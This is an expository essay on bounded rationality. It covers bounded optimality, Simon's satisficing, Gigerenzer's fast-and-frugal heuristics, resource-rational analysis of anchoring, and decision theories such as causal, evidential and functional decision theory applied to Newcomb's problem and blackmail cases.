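The universal program resembles Levin search, since both make up for missing information with a constant factor of extra computation. In Levin search, the unknown is which program will solve the problem, and the factor is 2^ℓ. The universal program handles an unknown deadline, and its factor can be as low as 4 because it already contains the best program for each deadline. The hard work of finding those programs was done beforehand.

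For problems in which only the running time and the correctness of the answer matter, asymptotic bounded optimality is the same as ordinary optimality up to a constant factor. Therefore, if such a problem has answers that can be checked quickly, and its fastest program has 100 bits, Levin search meets the definition with a *k* of about 10³⁰. Russell and Subramanian wrote that they would be happy with an asymptotically optimal program "unless *k* were enormous". But the definition sets no limit on *k*, so the standard has practical value only when someone also proves that *k* is small.

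### Who finds the program?

More than twenty years later, Russell explained in *Defining Intelligence* (2017) that he had wanted a definition of intelligence that was certain to have a solution. Bounded optimality has one because a finite machine can run only finitely many programs. Russell argued that designers should aim for the best of these programs.

Bounded optimality avoids the regress because an agent only has to run its program, not choose it or know that it is optimal. But somebody still has to find the program, and the definition doesn't count the effort that takes.

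The work of finding the best program can be small or hopelessly large. The designer of the mail sorter could find the best sequence in about a million steps because the only options were sequences of 40 known networks. The number of programs that fit in the chess computer's eight megabytes of memory has about 20 million digits, so nobody could test them all. John Binder showed that even the mail-sorter problem can become difficult, because any method that can only look up the probabilities of different deadlines one at a time needs exponentially many lookups in the worst case.

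To help construct the program, Russell and Subramanian considered a separate algorithm that uses past cases to learn one rule for each running time and estimate that rule's quality. If every learned rule is within 0.01 of the best possible rule for its running time, and every estimate is accurate to within 0.005, the program built from them falls at most 0.02 short of the optimum. For some classes of rules, a manageable number of cases is enough to reach this accuracy with high probability.

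A large design effort may be worthwhile for a machine that will sort millions of letters, because the effort per letter is tiny. But if an agent will make only one decision, looking for the best program for that decision may take more effort than thinking about the decision itself. Russell and Subramanian note that for a single decision in a single situation, bounded optimality coincides with type II rationality. Their way of avoiding the regress therefore helps most with agents that will face many similar decisions.

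The best program can also depend on a fact that nobody knows. Suppose the digit of π in Savage's bet is a 7, and the set of environments contains only that bet. The bounded-optimal program bets on 7 without calculating anything, since this program fits on the machine and wins. But only someone who already knows the digit can tell that it is the best program. Bounded optimality doesn't require the agent to be logically omniscient, but identifying the best program may still require logical omniscience. The standard becomes more sensible if the environments include bets on more digits than the machine can store, because the best program then has to calculate some of them. A designer who doesn't know the digits and can't compute them would still need credences about them, such as those a logical inductor provides, to compare programs.

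### Can a standard for one machine explain anything general?

A further objection is that the best program for one computer may not run on another with a different operating system. Changing the programming language doesn't affect which functions are computable, but it can change which program is best. The best program also depends on the environments, so an agent that is optimal in a simulation may fail in the real world. If the optimal programs for different machines and sets of environments have nothing in common, a researcher who finds one learns nothing about the others.

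Russell and Subramanian accept part of this. They expect the details of optimal designs to be "rather arcane", and they cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who considered how a philosophy department should select its PhD students and concluded that the best procedure might be neither elegant nor illuminating. Russell and Subramanian speculate that asymptotically optimal designs may stay much the same over a fairly wide range of machines. The machine would have to be large enough that small changes don't alter the best design, but not so powerful that perfect rationality becomes feasible.

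Theorems about whole classes of machines are a better answer. One is that some best sequence runs its rules in order of increasing quality, whatever the rules, the speed of the machine or the distribution of deadlines. Abraham Neyman proved another in 1985, about two players who play the Prisoner's Dilemma for a fixed number of rounds. Players with unlimited computing power defect in every round, because they have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so none in the round before it, and so on back to the first. But if each player is a simple machine with a limited number of internal states, they can cooperate in almost every round, and neither can gain by switching to another machine of the permitted size. The number of states may be large, but it must be less than exponential in the number of rounds. Russell and Subramanian count this as essentially a result about bounded optimality,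 with the limit on memory instead of speed. It explains how cooperation can arise, but it doesn't identify the best program for any particular machine.

An essay on Edge, a website where scientists write for general readers, recommends bounded optimality as a standard for people too. It suggests that when people depart from classical rationality, researchers may be comparing them to the wrong standard. The suggestion is reasonable but harder to test than a claim about a mail sorter, whose hardware and task are known exactly. A researcher who can choose what to assume about the brain's limits and the environments it is adapted to may be able to make many different habits look optimal.

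### Proofs since 1995

Later proofs have mostly concerned simple or abstract systems. In 2006, for example, Adi Livnat and Nicholas Pippenger showed that limits on a decision-making system can make conflicting parts the best design, even if the whole system has a single purpose. This result is also general, and it is surprising because a perfectly rational agent has only one set of preferences.

Automated machine learning comes closer to a practical search for the best program. A tool tries combinations of learning algorithms and settings on a dataset, usually within a time limit, and returns the most accurate one it finds. Some tools also control their own search. ML-Plan, for example, uses its results so far to determine when to stop exploring new algorithms and re-examine the most promising ones. The impression of Hüllermeier and colleagues in 2021 was that existing tools do not use their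 resources in a provably optimal way, partly because the designers had not explicitly treated the use of time and data as a decision problem.

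## The case that rationality is not optimisation

Bounded optimality is a less demanding standard than perfect rationality, but it still defines rationality as optimisation. Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), proposed a standard that does not require optimisation. He pointed out that expected utility theory requires an agent to know every possible outcome of every option, value each outcome, rank the values consistently and attach probabilities to the outcomes. He saw no evidence that people do this, or could, in choices of any complexity.

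Simon simplified the problem by dividing outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones. The agent examines options one at a time and takes the first whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. The threshold is the agent's *aspiration level*, and Simon soon named the rule *satisficing*. He tried the idea on two middle-game positions in chess. The next sixteen moves, eight by each player, can be played in about 10²⁴ ways. He looked for a sequence that led to a clearly won position rather than for the best sequence, which cut the number to examine to fewer than 100.

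### Selling a house

Simon's other example is someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers arrive one after another, and the seller must accept or reject each before seeing the next.

Suppose someone selling a house gets one offer a day, equally likely to be $12,000, $14,000, $16,000 or $18,000, and has to accept the third day's offer if the house is still unsold. A satisficer with a threshold of $15,000 has a one in two chance of selling on the first day and a one in four chance of selling on the second, for an average of $17,000 on either day. Otherwise the house sells on the third day for an average of $15,000. The overall average is $16,500.

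An optimiser works backwards. Waiting until the third day brings $15,000 on average, so the seller should refuse anything lower on the second day. Waiting until the second day is therefore worth $16,000 on average, which is the lowest price to accept on the first. This policy also averages $16,500. In an appendix, Simon derives the general rule that the optimal minimum price each day equals what the seller can expect from waiting and then following the optimal policy.

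The satisficer did as well as the optimiser without using any probabilities, but only because its $15,000 threshold happened to suit the market. If every offer were $10,000 higher, a seller with the same threshold would accept the first one and average $25,000, while the best policy would average $26,500. If every offer were $4,000 lower, the seller would wait until the last day and average $11,000 instead of $12,500.

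Simon therefore let the aspiration level rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. A seller can start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust, which Simon called "a more bumbling kind of rationality". An agent that finds nothing satisfactory can also look for new options, a step that maximising over a fixed list doesn't include. When Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one choice promised either a large profit or ruin, at odds they couldn't calculate, they tried to invent safer choices that the problem didn't allow.

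### Is satisficing just optimisation with search costs?

Many economists, following George Stigler's work of 1961, reply that a satisficer is an optimiser who counts the cost of searching. In some problems this is exactly right. Suppose the house seller has no deadline, but each day of waiting costs *c*. The best policy is to accept the first offer of at least *R*, where

*c* = the average amount by which the next offer exceeds *R*, counting lower offers as zero.

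With the four offers above and a daily cost of $500, *R* is $16,000, because only an $18,000 offer would beat it, and a one-in-four chance of gaining $2,000 is worth $500 on average, which equals the cost of waiting another day. If waiting costs $1,500 a day, *R* falls to $14,000. The optimal policy is satisficing with the right aspiration level. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) cites a similar result by Andrew Caplin and colleagues, who showed that satisficing with an adjustable aspiration level is the best strategy for certain problems in which information is costly.

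But to set *R*, the seller must know the probability of every offer and the cost of waiting, and both must stay the same. Simon had anticipated the reply. He agreed that one could speak of an optimal degree of persistence if an agent could measure payoffs and search costs on one scale, but his central claim was that agents in general don't know these costs. An economist may answer that a seller who doesn't know the probabilities can have credences about them, but the seller must then also work out what each offer reveals about later ones, which makes the calculation harder. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, conclude that optimising the search can take more knowledge and computation than a theory that ignores search costs.

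The reply also assumes that the agent can put all its goals on one scale. Simon's example is a choice between jobs that differ in salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige. A maximiser needs a complete ranking of the jobs, but a satisficer can set a minimum for each feature without deciding how much of one is worth giving up for another. Engineers sometimes do something similar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when there is no sound way to combine several measures of a machine learning system, they may maximise one, such as accuracy, and set thresholds for the rest, such as false alarms and running time.

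So the reply works for a dealer who has sold hundreds of similar houses and can estimate the offers. An economist can still say that someone selling once in an unfamiliar town behaves *as if* optimising, but that gives the seller no way to choose a threshold.

### Rules that fit their surroundings

Simon argued that rational behaviour depends on the structure of the environment as well as on the limits of the mind. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues developed the environmental half of the theory. They call a heuristic *ecologically rational* to the degree that it fits the environment in which someone uses it. They judge a heuristic by its success in the world, and coherence matters only if it contributes to that success.

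In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) give the example of a fielder catching a ball that is already high in the air. The fielder could in principle calculate the ball's path from its speed, spin and angle, and from the wind. Experiments indicate that players instead watch the ball, start running, and adjust their speed to keep the angle of their gaze constant. This brings them to the landing point without their calculating where it is.

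Leo Breiman and colleagues designed a procedure for sorting heart attack patients by risk that needs at most three yes-or-no answers. It classes a patient as high risk if their systolic blood pressure has fallen below about 91. Otherwise, a patient aged 62 or younger is low risk, and an older patient is high risk only if their heart is beating abnormally fast. Todd and Gigerenzer report that this procedure classified patients more accurately than some complex statistical methods that used far more measurements.

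### Take-the-best

The best-known rule of this kind is *take-the-best*, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein introduced in 1996. It is a way to infer which of two things scores higher on some scale, such as which of two German cities has more people. The rule relies on *cues*, facts that tend to go with a higher score, such as having a football team in the top league.

The user first ranks the cues by *validity*. Among all pairs of known cities where one has a top team and the other doesn't, the validity of the football cue is the proportion in which the city with the team is larger. If that happens in 87 pairs out of 100, the validity is 0.87. Take-the-best then has three steps:

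1. Look up the most valid cue for both cities.
2. If only one city has the feature, stop. If both have it or neither does, move to the next cue.
3. Infer that the city with the feature is larger.

Suppose the top cue is being the national capital, the second is hosting trade fairs and the third is having a football team. Neither city is the capital, so the rule moves to the second cue. Only the first city hosts trade fairs, so the rule picks it without checking for a football team. It would still pick the first city even if the second had a team and ten other features that large cities tend to have.

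In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best with multiple regression, tallying and the Minimalist rule on 20 data sets from psychology, sociology, biology and economics. One task was to infer which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Multiple regression, the standard statistical method, finds the cue weights that best fit the known cases. Tallying counts the cues in favour of each option, weighting them equally. The Minimalist rule works like take-the-best but looks up cues in random order. The researchers tested each method on the cases it had learned from (fitting) and on new ones (prediction).

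| Method | Cues used, on average | Correct when fitting | Correct when predicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fit the data best, but its accuracy fell nine percentage points on new cases, while take-the-best's fell four. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall that before seeing the results, experienced decision theorists guessed that take-the-best would predict 5 to 10 points worse than regression. The Minimalist rule's low score shows that using a single reason is not enough and that the order of the cues matters.

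Later tests compared take-the-best with stronger methods. In 2003 Nick Chater and colleagues tested it against a neural network and three other methods on the German cities. Take-the-best matched or beat them when it learned from up to 40 per cent of the cities, but did worse than them when it learned from more. However, the test cases included the ones the methods had learned from, which favours methods that fit those cases closely. When Henry Brighton tested only on new cities, take-the-best did better than the other methods at every sample size. It doesn't do best on every problem, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2016 comparison in which at least one simple rule predicted well for almost every data set, but no single rule predicted well for all of them.

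### Why ignoring information can help

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain these results with a standard formula from statistics. If one measures error by squaring the gap between prediction and truth, then on average

total error = bias² + variance + noise.

*Bias* is the gap between the truth and a method's average prediction across all the samples it might have learned from. *Variance* is how much its predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the variation in the data that no method can predict.

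Suppose a simple method has a bias of 2 and a variance of 1, and a flexible one has no bias but a variance of 9. Leaving out noise, their mean squared errors (bias squared plus variance) are 5 and 9, so the simple method predicts better. If ten times as much data cuts each variance to a tenth, the errors become 4.1 and 0.9, and the flexible method predicts better. Simple rules are therefore most likely to outperform flexible ones when data are scarce.

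Gigerenzer and Brighton demonstrate the effect with curves fitted to temperatures over a year. They invented a place whose true temperatures follow a cubic curve, then drew samples of 30 noisy readings. Quadratic curves can't match the true pattern, so they are biased. Tenth-degree curves can match it, but they also fit the noise, and they predicted worse than the quadratic curves.

Take-the-best ranks each cue separately and ignores the correlations between cues. A greedy version recalculates each cue's validity for the pairs that the earlier cues left undecided. The simple version predicted better in one artificial environment, but the greedy version predicted better in another, even though take-the-best had no bias there. In both cases the difference came almost entirely from variance. Ignoring correlations often improves predictions in real data, but it can also make them worse.

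The formula, however, applies to squared error, whereas the 20 comparisons counted answers as right or wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that bias and variance don't simply add up under that kind of scoring. The general lesson about flexible methods and small samples still holds, but the formula alone doesn't account for the scores in the table.

Bayesians can also reply that tallying and take-the-best are limits of Bayesian inference as certain priors become infinitely strong, which Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love proved in 2018. A prior acts like extra data. If an agent's prior favours a weight of 1 for some cue, with the force of *s* observations, and *n* real observations suggest a weight of 3, its estimate might be (1 × *s* + 3 × *n*)/(*s* + *n*). If *s* = 0, the estimate is 3, as the data suggest. As *s* grows without limit, the estimate approaches 1 whatever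 the data show. For take-the-best, the prior is roughly a fixed assumption that correlations between cues don't matter.

Parpart and colleagues varied the strength of the prior, with ordinary regression at one extreme and the heuristics at the other. An intermediate strength gave the best predictions in all their simulations. They conclude that discarding information is never optimal if computation is not a constraint, and that heuristics succeed because their built-in assumptions are close to true.

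This is a strong reply to the claim that less information is better in itself, but a weaker objection to ecological rationality, which was always about how well a rule fits its environment. The intermediate prior is best only if someone knows roughly how strong to make it, and a person who looks up two cues gets most of the benefit with far less work.

### Shortcuts as the best use of a limited brain

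Lieder and Griffiths try to bring heuristics back under optimisation. Their method, *resource-rational analysis*, applies bounded optimality to people. They define the best heuristic for a situation as the one, among those that a brain can execute, with the highest value of

expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and mental resources used.

A researcher first describes the problem that a mental ability solves, then proposes which basic operations the mind has available, such as counting or recalling, and how much time or effort each one takes. The researcher next derives the algorithm that best balances performance against time and effort, tests it against people's behaviour, and revises the assumptions if the two don't match.

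Lieder and Griffiths distinguish their approach from Stigler's, in which the searcher has to solve the optimisation problem. On their account, evolution, learning and childhood development have already done most of the optimising, so people can use a simple rule without knowing why it is good. This answers the objection that constrained optimisation demands too much thinking. It doesn't show that these processes got close to the optimum, and Lieder and Griffiths accept that people's heuristics probably aren't perfectly resource-rational.

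The method also produced a heuristic that nobody had described before, which combines satisficing with take-the-best. In the task, participants choose between several bets whose payoffs are hidden until they click on them. For problems with low stakes and one outcome much more likely than the rest, a computer derived the strategy of checking the bets' payoffs for the most likely outcome until one is high enough, then choosing that bet. In a follow-up experiment, people used this strategy specifically in the problems for which it was optimal.

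A similar analysis makes sense of the guessers in Simon's report, who picked each symbol about as often as it appeared. Suppose one of two answers is right 90 per cent of the time, and a person can't access that figure directly but can imagine an outcome in one second. Following one imagined outcome is right 82 per cent of the time, and following the majority of three is right about 88 per cent of the time. If acting takes three seconds, the first method gives about 12 right answers a minute and the second about 9. Edward Vul and colleagues showed more generally that one imagined outcome is enough when acting takes up to three times as long as imagining. Their model predicts more deliberation when the stakes rise, and in experiments people move towards always choosing the more common option as the payments grow.

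### Anchoring

*Anchoring* is the tendency for an estimate to stay close to a number the person has just considered. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974, participants watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among participants who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, although the number obviously had no bearing on the answer.

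Lieder and Griffiths explain this as a reasonable decision to stop thinking. In their model, the mind starts from the anchor and proposes random adjustments, accepting or rejecting each with probabilities that would eventually lead to the Bayesian answer. Each adjustment takes about the same time, but later ones remove much less error than early ones.

In a simplified version, suppose unlimited thought would lead to an answer of 35, each adjustment halves the remaining gap, and each point of error costs 1. If an adjustment costs 5, someone who starts at 65 faces these totals:

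- no adjustments: 30;
- one: 15 + 5 = 20;
- two: 7.5 + 10 = 17.5;
- three: 3.75 + 15 = 18.75.

Two adjustments are best, and the person answers 42.5. Someone who starts at 10 should also stop after two adjustments, at about 29. Each answer is biased towards its anchor, as in the experiment.

Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues tested the theory in 2018 with a task in which they controlled what people knew and separately varied the penalties for taking time and for making errors. People adjusted less when the time penalty was higher and more when the error penalty was higher, whether they had produced the anchor themselves or received it from the experimenter. This is better evidence than the original finding because the theory predicts how the bias changes as well as its existence. But the experiment tests only the direction of the change, and many theories that don't involve an optimum also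 predict that people will work harder when accuracy is rewarded.

### Can the theory be wrong?

A critic can object that this result depends entirely on setting the cost per adjustment at 5. At a cost of 1, the two people should answer about 37 and 33, with hardly any anchoring. The earlier worry about judging people by bounded optimality applies here too, since researchers could choose the costs to fit the behaviour.

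Lieder and Griffiths' procedure invites this worry, since a failed prediction leads the researcher to revise the assumed limits and try again. To guard against it, they say that the limits should rest on separate evidence and that the analysis may end with people still well short of the optimum. They describe the method as a tool for building models, not as a new standard for judging people, though it sometimes shows people falling short of the optimum. In experiments, people judging which way a cloud of dots is moving collect more evidence than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy allows. In a planning task, people achieved about 86 per cent of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time, and their mental steps agreed with the optimal strategy about 55 per cent of the time.

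A 2022 study of planning by Frederick Callaway and colleagues also had mixed results. People changed their strategies between environments much as the optimal model did, and no single heuristic fitted their behaviour as well. But they also departed from the model in systematic ways. Callaway and colleagues suggest that further mental limits may explain these departures, which is reasonable, but critics distrust this kind of explanation.

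In a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths' paper, Eric Mandelbaum and colleagues describe cases where the mind seems to update in the opposite direction from the one Bayes' theorem prescribes. Some people who read evidence against their opinion become more confident in that opinion. When people lift two objects of equal weight but different sizes, the smaller one feels heavier. They expected the larger one to be heavier, so a compromise between expectation and sensation would make the larger one feel heavier. A shortage of time or effort can explain why someone adjusts a belief too little, as in anchoring, but it doesn't obviously explain why they would adjust it in the wrong direction.

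Lieder and Griffiths had discussed a related puzzle. Vertical lines are common, so a Bayesian who sees a nearly vertical line unclearly should judge it to be closer to vertical than it is, but people err the other way. Xue-Xin Wei and Alan Stocker explain this by supposing that the brain devotes more capacity to common angles, which makes its signals precise near the vertical and coarser further away. A blurred signal then fits a range of angles that stretches further on the side away from vertical, and the estimate shifts that way. Mandelbaum and colleagues doubt that limited capacity can explain the reversals in their two cases as well. A Bayesian who believes a source is dishonest may rationally move away from what it reports, but that reversal is explained by the prior rather than by limited resources.

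Saying that the mind *approximates* Bayesian inference doesn't explain how a brain does it, because Dagum and Luby's theorem implies that approximation can be as intractable as exact calculation. Closeness to the Bayesian answer may also be the wrong goal, since Joshua's nearest coherent credences led him to a worse choice. Lieder and Griffiths' formula avoids this problem because it scores the utility of the result. But in their step-by-step procedure, researchers trade resources against the accuracy of the approximation, which is equivalent to scoring utility only if greater accuracy leads to better results.

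### When would a bounded agent be Bayesian?

In *Bayes, Bounds, and Rational Analysis* (2018), the philosopher Thomas Icard reverses the usual order of explanation. He starts from a notion of rationality for agents with limited computation, then asks when such an agent would reason in an approximately Bayesian way. He illustrates the approach with a measure of the resources reasoning uses, inspired by thermodynamics.

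A simple cost of this type shows how the bounds can decide the matter. Let P(*h*) be the agent's prior for hypothesis *h*, L(*h*) the probability of the evidence if *h* is true, and Q(*h*) the new credence. Score the new credences as

Σ Q(*h*) ln L(*h*) − λ Σ Q(*h*) ln(Q(*h*)/P(*h*)).

The first sum rewards credence in hypotheses that fit the evidence. The second measures how far the agent has moved from its prior, and λ sets the size of the penalty for moving. The best new credences are proportional to P(*h*) × L(*h*)^(1/λ), which matches Bayes' theorem only when λ = 1. In the earlier example of a coin that is either fair or two-headed, the agent's best credence that the coin is two-headed after seeing one head is 2/3 if λ is 1, 0.59 if λ is 2, and 0.80 if λ is 1/2.

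Icard and Noah Goodman had earlier studied how much of one's knowledge to use in a causal judgement. They found that it is often best to consider only the one to three most relevant variables. Ignoring the rest looks like an error by the standard of full Bayesian inference, but it may be rational for a mind that needs extra computation for each variable it considers.

Thorstad's *Inquiry Under Bounds* moves further from the Bayesian picture. He applies rationality first to inquiry, and judges an inquiry by the consequences the inquirer has reason to expect. Suppose someone planning a new kitchen expects to pay €4,000 for cupboards, €3,000 for labour and €8,000 in total, with nothing else to buy. These estimates are inconsistent, but if a builder's quote will replace all three tomorrow, spending an evening reconciling them would achieve nothing, so it is rational to leave them alone.

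Thorstad retains a role for maximisation, since his level separation still judges methods by expected utility. But he rejects coherence as the test and doesn't require the inquirer to calculate the maximum. The Minimalist rule shows that an incoherent method can earn more than a coherent one. Because it picks its cues at random each time, it can rank one city above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. Regression gives every city one score, so its rankings can't form such a cycle. Yet if a right answer earns $1 and each cue costs a cent to look up, the scores from the 20 data sets give Minimalist an average of 62.8 cents per comparison, compared with 60.3 for regression and 68.6 for take-the-best.

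## The best act or the best decision procedure

A method of deciding affects the result through the choice it produces and the effort it takes. If others can predict how an agent decides, the method can also affect which situations the agent faces. A method that picks the best act in every situation may then lead the agent into worse situations than another method would.

### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the standard example in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version with a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, while box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only B. The predictor put the million in B if she predicted that the agent would take only B, and otherwise left B empty.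 She has left by the time the agent chooses, and the contents of the boxes can no longer change.

| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

People who take one box receive an average of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. People who take both receive an average of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Yet in each column of the table, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. The conflict arises even with a much less accurate predictor, since one-boxers do better on average once her accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent.

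### Evidence and causes

The two standard theories both tell an agent to maximise expected utility, but they differ over which probabilities to use.

An agent that follows *evidential decision theory* conditionalises on each act in turn, as if it had just learned that it would perform that act. It then chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Learning that it will take one box would make it 99 per cent sure that B is full, so it takes one box.

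An agent that follows *causal decision theory* uses a model of what causes what to recalculate, for each act, the probabilities of only the things that act would affect. All other probabilities stay the same. If its credence that B is full is *p*, taking one box is worth 1,000,000*p* and taking both is worth 1,000,000*p* + 1,000, so it takes both whatever *p* is.

Evidential agents do worse when an act is a sign of something it can't influence. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example from Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). A homeowner hears a rumour of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 in exactly two cases: there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. An evidential agent who receives the letter pays, because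 paying would be proof that the house is free of termites. A causal agent refuses, because the payment does nothing about termites. If the chance of termites is 10 per cent, someone disposed to pay gets the letter in the 90 per cent of cases without termites, and so loses $900 more on average than someone disposed to refuse.

Causal agents have trouble with a different story. Death, who predicts the agent's choices perfectly, will come tomorrow to the city where he predicts she will be. Staying in Damascus is free, fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000, and survival would be worth $1,000,000. A causal agent who expects to stay thinks Death will be in Damascus and so wants to flee, but once she expects to flee, she wants to stay. Suppose she settles on a credence of about one half for each city. She still evaluates each city as though Death's location didn't depend on her choice, so her chance of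 survival looks like about one half. She would therefore refuse to pay $1 for a truly random coin that Death can't predict, although the coin would raise her real chance from zero to one half. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, replies that most causal decision theorists don't accept that their theory gets cases like this wrong.

### Can a good disposition make a bad act rational?

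Derek Parfit described a traveller dying in the desert. A driver offers a lift into town if the traveller will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal but detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Once in town, the traveller gains nothing by paying, so neither a causal nor an evidential agent would pay. If they know this about themselves, they can't sincerely promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave them behind. If death counts as a loss of $1,000,000, a traveller who would pay loses $10,990 on average, and one who wouldn't loses $990,000.

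It is clearly better to be disposed to pay, but philosophers disagree about whether this makes the payment itself rational. David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that it does, because an act inherits the rationality of the disposition it expresses. Parfit argued that it doesn't. In one of his examples, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens a safe, and the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. It is rational for him to take the drug even though he then acts irrationally. Parfit called this *rational irrationality*.

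The philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, reaches a similar verdict by assessing acts and dispositions separately, much as Thorstad's level separation assesses methods and acts separately. MacAskill avoids Parfit's label because he calls the disposition rational and the act irrational, so no single thing is both.

Schwarz points out that an agent can also get the benefits of such dispositions by having different values. If someone would rather be exposed than give in to a blackmailer, refusing to pay is the best act even under causal decision theory. If Schwarz were designing an agent to succeed in a world like ours, he would have it follow causal decision theory and care about others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise.

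### Choosing the output of an algorithm

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Gauthier that the traveller should pay. In their *functional decision theory*, an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, which other people may also compute or predict. Two working calculators give the same answer to the same sum, although neither affects the other. Likewise, an accurate prediction of the agent matches what the agent does.

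The procedure has three steps:

1. Build a model of the world that includes a variable for the output of one's own decision function in the present situation. Mark everything that depends on this output, such as one's own act, the act of an exact copy, or an accurate prediction.
2. For each possible output, set the variable to that output and recalculate everything that depends on it, leaving the rest unchanged.
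3. Return the output with the highest expected utility.

In Newcomb's problem, the prediction depends on the output of the agent's decision procedure, so the agent compares an expected $990,000 from taking one box with $11,000 from taking both, and takes one. In the XOR blackmail problem, whether the house has termites doesn't depend on that output, so the agent refuses to pay the money the letter demands. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death's location depends on the output, so the agent stays in Damascus and saves the $1,000 it would cost to flee to Aleppo.

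*Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, applies this idea to whole policies. The agent calculates the expected utility of each available policy from its prior, including the policy's effects wherever someone runs or predicts it. It then does whatever the best policy prescribes for what it actually observes. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of their theory that compares policies.

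The difference from the standard theories is clearest when both boxes are transparent. The predictor now fills B if she predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind when it sees that B is full. If the agent always takes both boxes when B is empty, a policy of taking only B when it is full earns 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000, or $990,010, on average, compared with $11,000 for always taking both. An updateless agent therefore takes only B when it is full, whereas causal and evidential agents take both boxes.

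MacAskill objected that judging choices by a prior ignores evidence. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but then tried both and preferred hummus, should choose hummus. Abram Demski, a researcher on decision theory, replied that "choose whichever I turn out to like" is itself a policy, and that it has a higher expected value under the prior than "always choose avocado". An updateless agent can respond to everything it observes, and in most situations the best policy leads to the same acts as updating on the evidence would.

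### What if a fixed computation returned something else?

The second step of functional decision theory requires the agent to suppose, for each option in turn, that its decision function returns that option. The function's output is as fixed as the sum 6,288 + 1,048 = 7,336, so for every option but one, the agent has to suppose something mathematically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to do this, and they assume that the agent's model already shows what depends on the output. They consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though that supposition may be a contradiction.

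Schwarz draws the opposite lesson from mathematics. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians accept everything that follows from the false supposition, and everything follows from a contradiction. If the agent reasons like this, supposing that its function returns "take both" implies both that box B is empty and that it is full. Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who takes both boxes, which is at least possible. This would avoid the contradiction, but one would still have to specify what else changes with the agent's character.

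Demski grants that the problem is serious. Logical induction assigns credences to the results of unfinished computations, but so far it has produced only something close to an evidential theory for them. He argues that causal decision theorists face the problem too. If the agent is a program and the laws of physics are mathematical, then imagining the agent acting differently also means imagining that a fixed computation has a different result. Game theory offers a partial solution, provided someone has already drawn a game tree that shows each point at which the policy determines a move. One can then compare policies by putting each into the tree in turn, without supposing anything impossible.

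Functional decision theory needs a way to tell which systems run the agent's algorithm. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign where an ordinary one shows none, and the reverse. If a minus sign means "positive" in that country, the two calculators do the same computation; otherwise they do different ones. He argues that no physical fact about the calculators determines which is the case, so there is also no fact about whether a predictor ran the agent's algorithm.

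Many predictors wouldn't run the agent's algorithm. Suppose the predictor knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. On the most natural reading, her guess doesn't depend on the agent's algorithm, so an agent following functional decision theory takes both boxes, even though one-boxers end up richer on average. MacAskill thinks this removes much of the reason for adopting the theory. Demski is less sure that one should take only one box when the prediction is so crude. If his doubt is justified, one-boxers' tendency to be richer isn't enough to justify one-boxing, and a defender of the theory has to explain why it matters how the predictor made her guess.

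### Keeping to the policy when it hurts

Following the best policy can mean refusing blackmail even after the threat arrives. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to publish something that would cost the victim $1,000,000 unless he pays $1,000, and she makes the threat only if she predicts that he will pay. If she mistakenly threatens 0.09 per cent of the victims who would refuse, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000, so a functional agent refuses. If her error rate were 0.11 per cent, refusing would cost $1,100 on average, and the agent would pay.

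Schwarz considers such a refusal insane. Once the threat has arrived, he writes, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that he can't prove this from premises his opponents would accept.

In MacAskill's starker example, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn him to death if he takes it, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that he would take Right. Her predictions were wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. She wrote a note explaining that she had predicted Right. She is now long dead and the agent is the last person alive, so his choice can't influence anyone else. According to MacAskill, a functional agent takes Left.

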